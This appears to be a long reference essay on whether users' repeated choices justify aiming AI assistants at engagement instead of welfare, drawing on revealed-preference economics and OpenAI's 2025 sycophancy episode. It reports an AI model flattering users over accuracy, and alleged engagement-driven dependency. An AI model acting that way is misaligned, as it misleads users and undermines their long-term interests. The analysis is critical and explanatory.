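# Revealed preference as an objection to welfare-based targets for AI assistants

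## What an AI assistant can be aimed at: use, satisfaction or welfare

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022. People use assistants for homework, code, medical questions and, increasingly, companionship and personal advice. Some people who build or study assistants think developers should aim them at users' welfare, meaning how well users' lives go for them. A welfare-based target is an objective or test that scores an assistant by its effect on welfare, regardless of how much people use it.

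The revealed-preference objection to welfare-based targets comes from economics. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose when they have alternatives, and call the resulting ranking a revealed preference. An adult who opens the same assistant every evening could have phoned a friend, read a book or opened a competitor's app. According to the objection, the repeated choice shows that the assistant is good for them, and a developer who aims at anything else puts its own judgement in place of the user's. Whether that is right depends partly on what else a developer could aim at, and on how a measurement shapes a product.

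### How an assistant comes to have an objective

An assistant's objective is whatever its developer trains, tunes or selects it to achieve. It results from many decisions about what to score and how much each score should count. The developer makes some of these decisions during training and others when it compares finished versions or looks at its sales and traffic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of how a company trains and approves updates to an AI assistant. OpenAI published it because it had had to withdraw a ChatGPT update a few days earlier. The company starts with a language model that has learned to continue text, and first trains it on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are graded, and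 training makes highly graded responses more likely. The sources of these grades are called reward signals. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it.

The weights matter as much as the list. Take two replies to someone's weak business plan, and suppose that the total reward is *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × user approval. The candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval; the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.8, the candid reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards flattery although nobody asked for it. (The numbers are invented, and real systems combine their signals in more complicated ways.)

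User approval reaches the training process through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, and through direct comparisons, in which ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day, and that they were a large part of why people took to GPT-4o, for a time the default model. People at OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization". According to the Journal's sources, early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, even though people preferred their answers.

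To choose between candidate versions, the company runs them through fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to them, and then conducts an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use with those of other users. This process sets the objective as well as checking quality. If the company trains ten versions and releases the one whose users come back most often, it has selected for return visits, even if no reward signal in training contained any information about them.

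*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe an update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best results on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt wrong because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days.

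The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI traced it to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not require releases to pass a test for sycophancy, and it said it went ahead because trial users had reacted well.

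A defender of revealed preference can fairly point out that users also exposed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that complaints came in right away and that OpenAI went back to an earlier version over a weekend. But the users who complained were the most vocal ones, and they were reacting in public while seeing other people's absurd examples. The trial users' clicks and visits had favored the new version. The version OpenAI restored had been in service for about a month, and it was also one of those that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called too sycophantic.

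Besides the measures used in training and testing, a company tracks how well its product is doing as a business. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the same reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues, who were more used to judging a system by whether it impressed people, asked why it mattered whether anyone used it. By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. These figures do not enter the model's training directly, but they affect the model indirectly by influencing which projects get staff and which releases count as successes.

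### Four quantities a developer could measure

Suppose that a recently divorced man talks with an assistant for three hours every evening. The developer's logs contain the minutes he spends, his messages and his daily visits, which all measure use, or engagement. Collecting this data costs almost nothing because the servers record it anyway. If the man presses thumbs-up after a kind reply, the developer also has a measure of his satisfaction at that moment. Ratings are also cheap to collect, but they cover only the replies that people bother to rate, and they don't measure whether the advice worked.

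Considered approval is the man's own judgement that the use was worthwhile, made later, away from the product, and knowing what those evenings did to his sleep, friendships and work. It takes more effort to find out because it can't be logged on a server. Someone has to ask him well after the event, and his answer will depend somewhat on how the question is worded. Welfare is how well his life is going for him. It can't be measured directly either, so researchers rely on questionnaires about loneliness, mood or life satisfaction, and they need a comparison with similar people who used the assistant less or not at all.

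Use, satisfaction, considered approval and welfare can diverge in almost any combination. The man may return every night and dislike most of the sessions. He may like every reply and still say in the spring that he should have been ringing his brother. He may even look back with approval on months that left him worse off, since people misremember and tend to defend what they have put time into. For anyone concerned with welfare, the other three are measurable proxies for it, and the practical question is how inaccurate each one is and in which cases.

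Developers can study welfare more directly. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents joint work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. On average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's summary, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used ChatGPT most. This correlation does not show whether long use made people lonelier or lonely people used it for longer, but it is evidence against treating minutes of use as a simple measure of benefit. The study also took months of work to produce one estimate, whereas A/B tests routinely produce figures on use.

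### Three theories of welfare

Any claim that one proxy is better than another assumes some view of what welfare is, and philosophers have three standard views.

According to hedonism, welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, the divorced man's evenings are good for him if they and their effects make his life feel better.

The desire theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Many of its defenders count only the desires a person would still have after learning the relevant facts.

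On an objective-list theory, several goods, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement, benefit a person even if they don't want or enjoy them. So the man could be content and have everything he asks for, but still lack something important if the assistant has crowded out his friends.

The revealed-preference objection fits most easily with the desire theory. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, and choices show what one wants, it is a short step from "he keeps choosing it" to "it is good for him". A hedonist must also assume that people are good at choosing what will bring them pleasure, and someone who accepts an objective list must make the still stronger assumption that people tend to choose what is on the list. Even under the desire theory, the inference can fail, because the man may want company tonight but want more deeply to rebuild a life with other people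 in it, and his evening log-in is evidence only of the first desire. A version of the theory that counts informed desires therefore favours considered approval over measures of use.

### What OpenAI says it aims at

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) makes these distinctions. It rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The statement also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and promised to better measure usefulness over the long term, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

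In the same statement, OpenAI says it still looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is an argument from revealed preference. Return visits should arguably be treated differently from minutes of use, because each return is a new decision by someone who has had time to judge what the last session was worth. Minutes can add up without any decision, or because the assistant keeps failing at the task. But a person might return daily either because the tool is useful or out of a habit he would like to break, so this measure would count the man in the example as a success every night.

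Altman went further a week later. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o and restored it for paying subscribers who missed it, as Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* recounts. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI*, Altman wrote that heavy reliance on ChatGPT would be fine if people were getting good advice, making progress towards their own goals and growing more satisfied with their lives over years. He said it would be bad if they thought they felt better after talking but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)".

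In the parenthesis, Altman leaves the definition of a good life to the user, which a defender of revealed preference would welcome. But by using the word "unknowingly", he concedes that a user can choose the product, feel better for it and still be mistaken, which the same defender would resist. Together, these two points come close to considered approval, meaning the user's own standard applied with better information and over a longer period than one conversation. Altman offered no way of measuring this beyond saying that ChatGPT can talk to users about their short- and long-term goals.

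OpenAI repeated the main commitment after that summer. In November 2025 its spokesperson Hannah Wong gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same justification for watching return visits. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, OpenAI wrote that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. By then it had also set up a council of outside experts to help define what it calls healthy interactions with AI, which suggests that it did not think usage figures could define them.

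Meanwhile, OpenAI's commercial incentives were moving towards use. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This does not contradict the August statement, which had kept daily return as a sign of success, and daily user numbers can also grow because new people join. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman asked staff in December for "better use of user signals". Futurism took this to mean more engagement even if sycophancy increased, though the phrase could also mean using feedback carefully. Advertisements went live in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a later change to charging advertisers for each click, which ties part of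 the company's income to what users do on the screen. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) described more frequent use across a wider range of tasks as use that had "deepened".

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over false claims of safety. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their complaints also allege that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency, citing some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. The states and the company draw opposite conclusions from much the same behaviour, people coming back day after day. Their disagreement raises the question of what it shows when someone uses an assistant for hours a day.

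## Revealed preference in economics: what choices can and cannot show

The American economist Paul Samuelson started the theory of revealed preference in 1938 to explain what people buy without relying on utility in the old sense, a quantity of pleasure or satisfaction that nobody could measure. He was not trying to find out whether the purchases did anyone good. In older models, the economist derives a person's choices from their preferences. In Samuelson's theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, choice comes first and a preference ordering is only a formal representation of it. To apply the theory, an economist needs a list of prices and purchases, and usually an assumption that buyers would rather have more than less.

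### The axioms and a worked example

Suppose a student has $10 a week for help with coursework, and can spend it on hours with a paid AI assistant or with a human tutor. In week 1 an assistant hour costs $1 and a tutor hour $2. In week 2 the prices swap. The student spends the whole budget both times, on these combinations of hours (economists call them bundles):

| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
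|---|---|---|
| Bought in week 1: 2 assistant hours, 4 tutor hours | $10 | $8 |
| Bought in week 2: 4 assistant hours, 2 tutor hours | $8 | $10 |

In week 1 she could have bought the other bundle and had $2 left, so she seems to prefer the one she chose. In week 2 she chose the other bundle, although the first would now have cost her only $8. Both times she bought more of whatever was more expensive. If more help is better than less, no stable ranking of the two bundles fits both purchases.

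Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) give the standard definitions in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*. A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. The student violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if one bundle is directly revealed preferred to a second, the second is never directly revealed preferred to the first.

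The weak axiom only rules out contradictions between two bundles. With three or more goods, someone can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without reversing any single comparison. The generalised axiom, or GARP, excludes cycles of any length. If a chain of choices leads from one bundle to another, the person never buys the second when the first is strictly cheaper. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits GARP to the economist Hal Varian, who introduced it in 1982 and showed that it was equivalent to an earlier condition of Sydney Afriat's. The word "strictly" allows for indifference, so someone who likes two equally expensive bundles equally well may buy one this week and the other next week.

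Afriat proved the central result in 1967. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states it for any finite list of purchases at positive prices. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function fits them. A utility function gives every bundle a number, and it fits if the person always bought the affordable bundle with the highest number. If any utility function fits, so does one that is continuous, concave (roughly, extra hours add less and less) and increasing in every good.

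The theorem also turns the search for such a function into a small calculation. For each purchase *t*, at prices *p*ₜ, one looks for a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive weight λₜ, which works like the value of an extra dollar that week, so that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *p*ₜ − cost of bundle *t* at prices *p*ₜ).

For the student, these conditions become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both weights are positive, so no utility function of the required kind fits her purchases.

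Economists also measure how bad a violation is. The Afriat efficiency index is roughly the share of a person's budget not wasted by inconsistent choices. The student scores 0.8 because the choices become consistent only if we ignore cases where the rejected option would have saved 20% or less. Some experimenters disregard violations that score above 0.95.

### A compulsive user who passes

Now suppose a man with the same budget buys four assistant hours every week, whatever the price, and spends the rest on the tutor. He gets three tutor hours in week 1 and two in week 2. He has tried to stop using the assistant, loses sleep because of it, and learns nothing from it.

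His purchases are consistent. In week 1 he could have bought his week 2 bundle for $8, so the week 1 bundle is revealed preferred. The week 1 bundle would have cost $11 in week 2, more than he had, so buying something else does not contradict the earlier choice. Afriat's conditions hold with *u*₁ = 2, *u*₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2. One utility function that fits puts a very high value on each of the first four assistant hours, a modest value on tutor hours and almost none on further assistant hours.

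The 2 and the 0 come entirely from his receipts, which would have been the same even if those four hours had been the best part of his week. Calling the numbers "utility" adds no information about how he felt or what the sessions did to him.

His buying pattern is familiar in research on addiction. Heyman (2000), in *An Economic Approach to Animal Models of Alcoholism*, compares heavy drinking that persists despite its harms with inelastic demand, which is consumption that persists despite large price rises. But demand for insulin is inelastic too. Buying something steadily as its price rises shows that a person will give up a lot to keep consuming it, whether they take it as a medicine or out of compulsion.

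Experiments also suggest that people can pass tests of the revealed preference axioms in conditions where most of us would hesitate to rely on their judgement. Andreoni and colleagues describe a study by James Cox in which residents of a psychiatric hospital earned tokens they could spend only at the hospital's store. Almost all the patients' purchases satisfied the axioms. In another experiment they describe, even very drunk subjects chose fairly consistently. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* reports that hunger made no significant difference to consistency when people divided tokens between two lotteries. None of these studies shows that the subjects' choices were bad for them, but together they make it hard to treat passing as proof of sound judgement.

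The evidence on drug use is more mixed, and comes from measures of consistency other than GARP. According to *Temporal discounting and smoking cessation*, smokers who wanted to quit were no less consistent than non-smokers in a test of how people trade off rewards against delay. But the smokers who relapsed within 30 days had chosen less consistently beforehand than those who stayed abstinent. *The relationship between regular substance use and cost comparisons* found that people with more years of regular use were less consistent in choosing by the expected values of their options. Inconsistency may therefore sometimes be a symptom of a drug problem, but consistent choices don't show that someone's drug use is doing them good.

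Afriat's theorem itself has a deeper limitation. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, any purchases fit a person who is indifferent between everything. To get a test, economists assume that no one is ever completely satisfied, so that for every bundle there is a slightly different one the person would like better. Afriat's theorem implies that if purchases fit any preferences of that kind, they also fit preferences on which more of every good is always better. An economist with only a list of purchases could therefore never establish, as a critic of heavy use might claim, that someone would be better off with fewer assistant hours, because the same purchases would fit preferences on which fewer hours are worse equally well.

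### How little a free product can reveal

Passing the test is also weak evidence when almost anyone would pass. Someone who picked bundles at random along the two budget lines in the student's example would violate GARP only one time in nine. They would have to buy enough of the more expensive option in both weeks, and the chance of that is one in three each week.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, study how this changes with the number of goods. In their example with two goods and two budgets, 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises the share to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, if relative prices stay within bounds and keep differing across goods, the share that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added. It is at most *C*e^(−*cK*), where *K* is the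 number of goods and *C* and *c* are positive constants. A violation needs at least one purchase that leans heavily towards goods that were relatively expensive at the time. With hundreds of goods, nearly all possible ways of dividing a budget spread it too thinly to lean that heavily towards expensive goods.

Researchers do find violations when they design the choices to catch them. *Are consumers rational?* notes that two observed bundles can be enough to reject GARP. Andreoni and colleagues review a laboratory experiment with ten budgets and eight goods in which 57% of subjects violated GARP, although few did so severely. The experimenters could change the prices, but the same review explains that the test may be weak with ordinary annual spending data, because incomes grow and relative prices barely move.

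A free assistant is the extreme case. Its price in money is always zero, whereas Afriat's theorem requires positive prices. Time could serve as the price, since an hour with the assistant is an hour without something else, but then no pattern of use could violate GARP. Suppose the divorced man who talks to an assistant every evening has four free hours a night. However he fills them, the total is four hours, so no alternative ever takes less time than the one he chooses. He would pass whether he spent three hours with the assistant every night or four hours on Monday and none on Tuesday. A flat monthly subscription has much the same problem, because an extra hour adds nothing to the bill.

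A defender might correctly answer that a user who spends an hour with the assistant the night before an exam, or while a friend is visiting, gives up more than he would on an empty Sunday, and so reveals something about his preferences. But the developer's logs record only what he did with the assistant, not whether he turned down an invitation to do something else. Researchers can create a known price by paying people to stay away for a while, which produces better evidence about preference than counting visits does.

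### Three claims that share a name

So far "preference" has meant little more than a pattern in purchases. In the objection to welfare-based targets, it has to mean more. People who appeal to revealed preference may be making any of three claims:

- **The definition:** preference simply is choice. To say that someone prefers the assistant to a book is to say that they choose it when both are available.
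- **The evidence claim:** preference is a state of mind, and choice is the best evidence of it, better than what people say about themselves.
- **The welfare claim:** a person is better off when their preferences are satisfied.

The philosophers Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish the definition from a position close to the evidence claim. An economist can use only choices as evidence and still think that preferences are real mental states that cause those choices. They observe that the phrase "revealed preference" itself implies that behaviour is evidence of something else. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists believe in because of the traces they leave.

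Neither position includes the welfare claim, though economists often rely on it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe preference satisfaction as the standard by which neoclassical economics judges outcomes, and add that this standard becomes problematic if people's preferences shift with the context. Even if preferences were perfectly stable, the welfare claim would be a separate premise that Afriat's theorem does not support.

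The objection moves from "he keeps choosing the assistant" to "he prefers it", and then to "it is good for him". The first step relies on the evidence claim, and the second on the welfare claim. Defining preference as choice would make the first step trivial, but the second step would then become "whatever he chooses is good for him", which is what the objection set out to show. The welfare claim is attractive because it seems good for people to get what they care about or find worthwhile, and it loses that appeal if wanting something means only choosing it.

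### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known case against treating preference as choice in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that economists find the axioms reasonable because they already think of choices as expressing preferences. If preference is only a name for choice, the student did nothing odd by buying one bundle and then another. Her behaviour looks like a mistake only if we assume that she wanted something, and that the two purchases can't both have been the best way to get it. The idea that consistency is a mark of rationality thus depends on the psychology that the definition was supposed to replace.

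Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" attacks the link between choice and welfare. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done, and describe what they actually do. He writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

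The four can differ even when a person is neither confused nor weak-willed. Sen calls one such case commitment, in which a person knowingly does something that leaves them worse off because they think they ought to. A woman might sit up until two every night, using an assistant to draft benefit appeals for her neighbours, although she would be happier and healthier in bed. Her choice is free and informed, she would make it again, and it reveals what she thinks she should do. A developer would be wrong to treat her nightly log-ins as evidence of her own welfare.

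This gap probably doesn't matter much for someone chatting with an assistant at home, who has no duty to log in. It is likely to be wider at work, where people may use an assistant every day because their manager expects it.

Norms can also make sensible people look inconsistent. Dietrich and List discuss Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since he first prefers the medium apple to the small one and then the small one to the medium. Yet he is following a simple rule of manners. An economist who saw only the choices could explain them by politeness, by a wish for the host's approval or by an elaborate taste for apples that depends on the company. The obvious way to find out is to ask him. Dietrich and List conclude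 that explanations can predict the same choices yet differ in whether they are true, and that economists have good reason to use what people say, along with psychological evidence, to decide between them.

Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, accepts that nobody can judge a choice inconsistent without looking at its context and the person's motives, but denies that this conflicts with standard utility theory. The theory still holds if one describes the options more fully, so that "the medium apple when it is the largest left" is a different option from "the medium apple when a larger one remains". But the analyst then has to know what the choice meant to the guest before inferring his preference from it, and the same is true of a user's log-ins.

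### Choice, preference and belief

Even someone who accepts the evidence claim needs to know what a person believed when choosing. Dietrich and List give the example of a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. We explain the trip by his wish for coffee together with his belief that the café has some and the office doesn't. Without that belief, the trip wouldn't show that he wanted coffee.

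The philosopher Daniel Hausman draws the strongest conclusion from this, arguing in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thinks its defenders rightly wanted economics to be testable but wrongly concluded that it must not mention states of mind. That restriction causes the most obvious trouble in game theory, which studies situations where each person's result depends on what others do. A player's move depends on what the player expects the others to do, so it can't reveal the player's preferences over results unless we also know those expectations.

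A user asking an assistant about two medicines is in a similar position. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 10 to her and a wrong one −20, and that ringing a pharmacist is worth 4 once she allows for the trouble. If she believes that the assistant is right 90% of the time, she values asking it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so she asks it. If it is in fact right 70% of the time, asking it is worth only 1, and she would have done better to ring the pharmacist. Another user knows that the figure is 70% but minds mistakes less and values a wrong answer at −5. Asking the assistant is worth 5.5 to him, so he also prefers it to the pharmacist. Their log entries look the same, even though he got what he wanted and she would have rung the pharmacist if she had known how often the assistant is right.

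Experience can correct a user's beliefs about an assistant, so how much repeated choice reveals depends on how quickly and clearly the user finds out about mistakes. After a year, a programmer whose code either runs or doesn't has probably learned what the assistant is good for. It is much less clear that experience corrects beliefs about health advice the user never checks, or about the effect of a year of evening conversations with the assistant on a friendship, since the user can't compare that year with the same year without the assistant.

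### Gul and Pesendorfer's defence

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the economic theorists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give an uncompromising defence of choice data. They were writing against colleagues who wanted to test economic models with brain scans and use happiness as a measure of welfare. They argue that if a new psychological theory predicts choices that the existing theory does not, economists can test it by looking at choices, and that if it predicts nothing new about choice, it adds nothing to economics.

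Gul and Pesendorfer take an equally strict line on welfare. In passages quoted in the economist Noah Smith's blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they describe welfare analysis based on neuroscience as "a form of social activism", because it recommends that people change their preferences or that someone in authority intervene. Standard welfare economics, by contrast, takes preferences as given and evaluates how economic institutions perform. According to Dietrich and List, the only test of institutions that Gul and Pesendorfer readily accept is whether anyone could get more of what they would choose without someone else getting less.

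This division of labour has much to recommend it. An economist who wants to predict how many subscribers will leave after a price rise doesn't need to know whether they are happy. Critics have mostly objected to it as an account of economic science. Dietrich and List reply that what counts as evidence is never permanently fixed in any discipline, and that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists use pots to study ancient societies. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

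Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, their defence isn't enough to support the revealed-preference objection. In one of the passages Smith quotes, they write that the most an economist can learn from data on choices is "what the agent wants (or has chosen)" on a given occasion, which doesn't show that the agent benefits. They keep happiness out of economics by declining to ask whether people's aims are good for them, so their defence can't answer that question. If "welfare" is just their term for how far people get what they would choose, then "the assistant raises his welfare" only repeats that he chose it. A critic can accept all of this and still think that the man's evenings are making his life worse.

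Smith makes the related point that choices measure welfare only if somebody decides that choices are what should count. His main example, the many ways of adding up different people's utilities, has little bearing on a single user. But equating one person's good with that person's choices is also a value judgement, and it needs an argument just as a happiness standard does.

The charge of activism may be the part of the defence that matters most to an AI developer, and it does not depend on any view of what makes a life go well. Thoma (2020) describes an "anti-paternalist" ideal on which economists should not impose their own idea of what is good for a person, and should override that person's views about what to do only for the sake of others. Some philosophers base this ideal on the theory that a person's good depends on their own attitudes, but one can also hold it simply because adults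 are entitled to run their own lives. A defender who gives the second reason need not show that the divorced man's evenings are good for him. The dispute is then about who should decide, and a developer could leave the decision to him while believing he would be better off ringing his brother.

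## The objection, premise by premise

People who defend heavy use of AI tend to conflate two claims, that users know what is good for them and that the decision is theirs anyway. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to the full revealed-preference objection in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep people's relationships with AI friends and therapists healthy. Zuckerberg answered that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives. He said that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user thinks it is valuable, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong". Patel mostly agreed, but doubted that people who use TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. Fortune (2025) reports that Justin McLeod, who runs the dating app Hinge, was more critical of Zuckerberg's idea of AI friends and compared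 them to fatty food.

Sam Altman has put more weight on who decides. In October 2025, defending a plan to let verified adults generate erotica with ChatGPT, he said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Nolan 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). He did not claim that erotica would benefit anyone. FIRE, an American free-speech group, relies on the same idea in *The case for treating adults as adults*, where it opposes lawsuits over the psychological effects of chatbots on adults and counts the freedom to err as part of adulthood. But FIRE is writing about what courts should punish, which is a different question from what a company should train its model to do.

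Few people have applied the argument to chatbots by name, and none of these statements contains all of it. The following version is a reconstruction, which tries to make the objection as strong as possible:

1. People who use an assistant heavily could stop or switch at little cost.
2. Using it repeatedly teaches them what they get from it.
3. Under those conditions, their continued choice is better evidence that they benefit than any measure a developer could apply.
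4. Even where the developer knows better, the decision belongs to the adult user.

Therefore, a target that marks an assistant down for heavy use is either mistaken about what is good for users or wrongs them.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one mode that they train and test for long-term well-being and that users can switch on. It would reward things like reduced regret and progress towards a user's goals. It would not penalise hours as such, unlike a cruder target that took off one point for every hour above two that someone spends with the assistant in a day. But Anderson and colleagues also complain that companies reward continued interaction when less would be better, so their mode would sometimes have to favour a shorter conversation over a longer one that the user would have chosen.

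### Four heavy users

How plausible the premises are depends a lot on the user. Take four adults who all use an assistant for hours at a time. A programmer works with one for five hours a day because it is the quickest way to get her job done. The lonely divorced man from the earlier examples talks to one every night, and we will assume from here on that he enjoys it. A woman has decided several times to cut back, but each time has returned to her old hours within a week. A student gladly does all his coursework with an assistant and gets good marks, but learns less than he would have alone.

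A crude target that penalizes hours of use would treat all heavy users alike. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, suggests why that would be a mistake. It found that people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being, but people who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensely. These are only correlations, but a penalty on hours would have counted against intense users as a whole, who were doing better on average.

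### Leaving and learning

It seems easy to stop using an assistant. Several companies offer one for free, users don't sign long contracts, and they can leave by closing the window.

GPT-4o complicates the premise that users can easily switch assistants, because people who wanted that model could not get it from a competitor. Nolan reports that when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it, which called the experience "unique and irreplaceable". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. When OpenAI moved to retire the model again in early 2026, the hosts of a live podcast with Altman were getting thousands of messages about it, according to Fortune (2026).

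A defender of the objection can reply that the users were only losing something good. A patient who would hate to lose her doctor is not trapped by the doctor. This seems right to me, but the premise then needs to say more carefully that leaving does users little harm beyond the loss of the benefits they give up.

The woman who can't cut back finds stopping hard whether or not the sessions are worth anything. Nobody can tell from the petition whether its signatories were losing something valuable or just found the model hard to give up. The sum they would have accepted to give it up wouldn't separate the two either.

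The second premise holds only for effects that users can see for themselves. The lonely man knows better than anyone how talking to the assistant makes him feel that night. The student's experience misleads him, because he gets good coursework marks every week and won't find out how little he has learned until he sits an exam without the assistant. The woman who can't cut back, by contrast, has learned what she gets and thinks it isn't worth the hours, but she carries on anyway. Economists who model addiction as rational would describe her differently.

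Even people who sympathise with heavy users don't always assume that those users learn enough from experience. An opinion piece in the Coast Reporter argues against judging people who take AI lovers, but also calls for public education about what chatbots are and what problems can come from using them.

### Choice against the developer's measures

The classic argument for trusting people's choices comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. He adds that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

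An AI developer is an outsider of this sort. Anderson and colleagues concede that the outcomes that matter for well-being come late and are hard to observe at scale, so training relies on whatever is quick to measure. The developer also usually doesn't know what the user would have done without the assistant. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the harm done by a flattering chatbot depends on where the person would otherwise have gone for advice, which for most people is probably not an advice columnist or a chatbot instructed to condemn them. The lonely man, by contrast, has a fair idea whether he would have spent the evening with his brother or watching television.

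Suppose that dissatisfied people tend to leave, so that 80% of the remaining heavy users benefit. The developer has a questionnaire that correctly classifies 75% of those who benefit and 75% of those who are worse off. Among 1,000 heavy users, it flags 150 of the 200 who are worse off, but also 200 of the 800 who benefit, so most of the people it flags are benefiting. The questionnaire would have to classify more than 80% of each group correctly for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

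However, the 80% is invented, and easy exit and learning from experience would have to produce a similar figure in reality. If only half of heavy users benefit, three in four of the people flagged by the same questionnaire are worse off. Even at 80%, a flagged user has a 43% chance of being worse off, compared with 20% for heavy users in general. That is quite a good reason to ask someone how things are going, though a poor reason to cut them off. Other evidence can therefore be worth having even when choice is the best single piece of evidence.

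#### An experiment with choices and instructions

A defender can also argue that developers should trust what people do because people are bad at explaining what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with 267 American adults recruited online. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them, and then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the final 13 choices, once from the earlier choices alone and once from the instructions alone. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus could depend on what the agent picked.

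The model predicted 74% of the later choices correctly when given the earlier ones, 71% when given the instructions, and 65% when given no information about the person. Two earlier choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to catch departures from standard theory, but two easy ones raised accuracy only to 68%. Ellis and Huang also had the model describe each person's 13 choices in words. An agent using these descriptions reached 73%, which suggests that the information could be put into words but that people struggled to do so.

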